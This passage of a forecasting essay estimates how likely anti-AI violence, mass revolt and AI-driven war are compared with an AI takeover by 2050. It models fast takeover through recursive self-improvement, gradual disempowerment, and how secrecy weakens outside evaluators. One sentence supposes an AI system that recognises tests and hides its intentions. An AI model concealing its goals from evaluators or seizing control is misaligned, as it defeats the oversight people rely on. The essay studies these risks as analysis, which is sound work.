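The last factor, 0.2, is also the most generous, because it is the combined chance of passing four of the five tests of resemblance to Herbert's war. A revolt would need about a two-in-three chance on each test to reach that figure. Neither the Luddites nor the Swing rioters clearly passed any of the four. If the chance on each test were one in three, the overall probability would fall to about 0.02 percent, even with the first three factors unchanged.

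A chain like this can also make an event look less likely than it is. Ten steps with a 70 percent chance each give a combined chance of less than 3 percent, so almost any event looks nearly impossible if someone divides it into enough steps. This chain also leaves out other routes, such as a government that adopts the rebels' cause and supplies the army they lack.

Governments could go to war over AI without a popular revolt. The United States and its allies justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly by weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, and the invasion led to years of fighting. One long war of that kind in the roughly 80 years since 1945 suggests a chance of 1 − e<sup>−24/80</sup>, or 26 percent, of another by 2050. If there is a one-in-three chance that governments will come to fear their rivals' AI as much as those weapons, the chance of a war over AI is about 9 percent. With only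 one case to go on, that chance could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to 27 percent. Such a war is still probably more likely than a mass revolt, because governments already have the armies that rebels would have to build or win over. Most wars of this kind would not be Butlerian, since the attacker would usually want to keep its own AI.

On these estimates, a sudden takeover by 2050 has a 0.5 to 2.5 percent chance. That makes it about as likely as a mass revolt, more likely than a successful Jihad, and much less likely than a sustained campaign. Another scattered attack is almost certain.

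### Which would come first

Suppose that a backlash of some given kind begins at a constant rate b a year and a takeover happens at a constant rate t, and that neither affects the other. The chance that the backlash begins at time s, before any takeover, is proportional to b multiplied by e<sup>−(b + t)s</sup>, the chance that neither has happened yet. Adding this up over all future times gives the chance that the backlash comes first:

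b/(b + t)

If b is 5 percent and t is 1 percent, the answer is 5/6, or 83 percent. The formula doesn't predict when either will happen. At these rates, there is still about a 24 percent chance that neither will have happened by the end of 2050.

Setting b at 5 percent a year is reasonable for a sustained campaign, since it gives a 70 percent chance of one by 2050, the top of the earlier range. Setting t at 1 percent a year is pessimistic by the LEAP panel's standard, since it gives a 21 percent chance of takeover by 2050. A total of 2.5 percent requires a yearly rate of only about 0.1 percent, and at that rate the campaign would have a 98 percent chance of coming first.

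A mass revolt is much less likely to come before a takeover. A 1.5 percent chance of revolt by 2050 is about 0.06 percent a year. If the chance of takeover is 0.1 percent a year, the chance that the revolt comes first is 0.06/0.16, or 38 percent. If the chance of takeover is 1 percent a year, that falls to about 6 percent. The claim that a violent backlash would come before a takeover is therefore probably right for arson and gunfire but may well be wrong for revolution.

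The rates will not stay constant, however, and both probably depend on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, a takeover is unlikely and people have little reason to revolt. If it is fast, job losses and fear grow along with the danger of takeover. Suppose b is 2 percent and t is 0.1 percent in a slow world, and both are 10 percent in a fast one. The chance that the backlash comes first is 95 percent in the slow world but only 50 percent in the fast one, even though a backlash is five times as likely there in any given year.

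### How a backlash could change the danger

A backlash could also lower or raise the chance of a takeover. It might frighten governments into restricting AI, or make data centers so costly to protect that companies build fewer of them. But companies under attack might hide their projects or move them to countries with fewer rules, and governments might put the work under military secrecy. Outside evaluators would then learn less about dangerous models.

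Evaluators already have trouble telling the public what they know. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A company that feared for its employees' lives would have another reason to withhold information.

Suppose the takeover rate without a backlash is 1 percent a year, which comes to an 18 percent chance over 20 years. If a backlash halves the rate, the chance falls to 9.5 percent. If it drives development into secrecy and doubles the rate, the chance rises to 33 percent. Let q be the chance of the second result. The backlash leaves the overall danger unchanged when:

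(1 − q) × 9.5% + q × 33% = 18%

This gives a q of about 0.37. If the chance of driving AI into secrecy is higher than that, the backlash increases the risk of takeover on average, even though it would probably reduce that risk.

Peaceful opposition is more likely than violence to produce the favorable result. Voters and town councils have stopped or delayed dozens of data centers, while the attacks of 2026 have stopped none. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The models were already on the market, so this did not count as restricting a first release, but it showed that a government could act within days. Violence could make such restrictions harder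 to pass if it made their supporters look like extremists.

### Whether a takeover could be too fast to resist

The main argument for a fast takeover is that AI is beginning to speed up the research that improves it. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 has been roughly twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

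A simple series shows why this matters for a revolt. Suppose one major advance takes 12 months, and each advance halves the time needed for the next. An unlimited number of advances would then take:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

Every advance after the second would come in the last six months. Opponents who judged the danger by the first year would think they had much more time than they did. In *AI #195*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that AI systems able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if current trends continue, but that they also might not.

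No real process can follow that series to its end, because chips and power stations take time to build and experiments take time to run. Later advances may also be harder than earlier ones, so faster researchers may only keep the pace of progress steady. METR says much of the evidence it saw had more than one plausible interpretation. A doubling in the speed of research is strong evidence that AI now helps build AI, but weaker evidence that each doubling will cause the next.

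Even a very capable AI would have to gain control of armies, factories and electricity, and its attempts might expose it. Some LEAP panelists expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. But such a warning may not come soon. Experts put the chance of a harmful event by 2050 at 62 percent, with even odds that, if it happened by then, it would happen by 2035. That implies about a 31 percent chance of one by 2035. An AI system that recognized tests and hid its intentions might give no warning.

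A revolt can also spread quickly, as the Swing riots did from Kent across much of England within months. Large crowds could therefore resist a takeover that lasted several months, if they knew it was happening. They would not have an organized movement with years of preparation, and hammers or rifles would be little use against a system that had copied itself to many countries.

### Whether a gradual loss of power would leave people able to resist

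Gradual disempowerment would give people time to react, which a sudden takeover would not. In the account by Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, nobody attacks humans, but humans may end up living like "cattle in an industrial farm". Samuel Butler imagined a similar but much more comfortable fate in 1863.

The difficulty is that people lose the means to resist along with everything else, once rulers need neither their work nor their loyalty. Suppose that machines do a share x of the work, that public anger rises in proportion to x, and that people's leverage falls in proportion, to 1 − x. If the pressure for a successful revolt depends on the product of the two, it is:

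x(1 − x)

The pressure is greatest when machines do half the work (x = 0.5). Before that, people have leverage but aren't angry enough to use it, and afterward they have too little leverage left to act on their anger. At x = 0.9 the pressure has fallen to 0.09, the same as when machines did a tenth of the work. The rebels in Critch and Tsimerman's story about robots with legal rights act at about this stage.

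The model assumes people react only to what has already happened. Jedlička finds a similar gap in a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights reinforce one another until society collapses. He argues that both she and Kulveit include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it.

In practice, people also act on what they expect. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers expect a sound bank to fail and make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that is caused by the expectation of superhuman AI and could happen before such AI exists. In the simple model, fear of a future loss would make anger peak earlier, when people still had most of their leverage. This is the best argument for expecting a mass revolt, and it doesn't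 require AI to have taken many jobs.

So far, people who expect humans to lose influence to AI have mostly responded with votes, lawsuits and moratoriums. If these slow the loss, people will have less reason to revolt. Even if they fail, the early warning could help people resist, because they would already be organized. But if the change is very gradual, there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that it is time to resist, particularly if AI is making most people richer.

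### Likelihood and severity

The most likely forms of violence are also the least deadly. If anti-AI attackers struck three times a year and one attack in ten killed one person, they would kill about seven people by 2050. The American Civil War killed about 2 percent of the country's population, which would be nearly seven million people today. Even with a 0.3 percent chance of happening, a Jihad on that scale would have an expected death toll of about 20,000 (the deaths multiplied by the probability).

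An AI catastrophe that killed 10 percent of humanity would kill about 830 million people. LEAP's 1 to 5 percent chance of this by 2050 implies an expected toll of at least 8 to 42 million deaths, more than a million times the toll from scattered attacks. So someone can reasonably spend a career preventing takeover while believing arson is far more likely. Police and local officials have equally good reason to concentrate on arson, because they can act against it and it will probably happen in some town this year or next.

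The number of deaths doesn't fully measure how bad an outcome is. A takeover could permanently end self-government without killing anyone, while societies can recover from a war that kills millions. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and philosophers disagree about how much worse that makes it than the deaths alone.

However many people a disaster might kill, the value of an act meant to prevent it depends on how much it reduces the chance of the disaster. If an attack is more likely to drive AI development into secrecy than to slow it, the attack may raise that chance, and a larger possible death toll then makes the attack worse.
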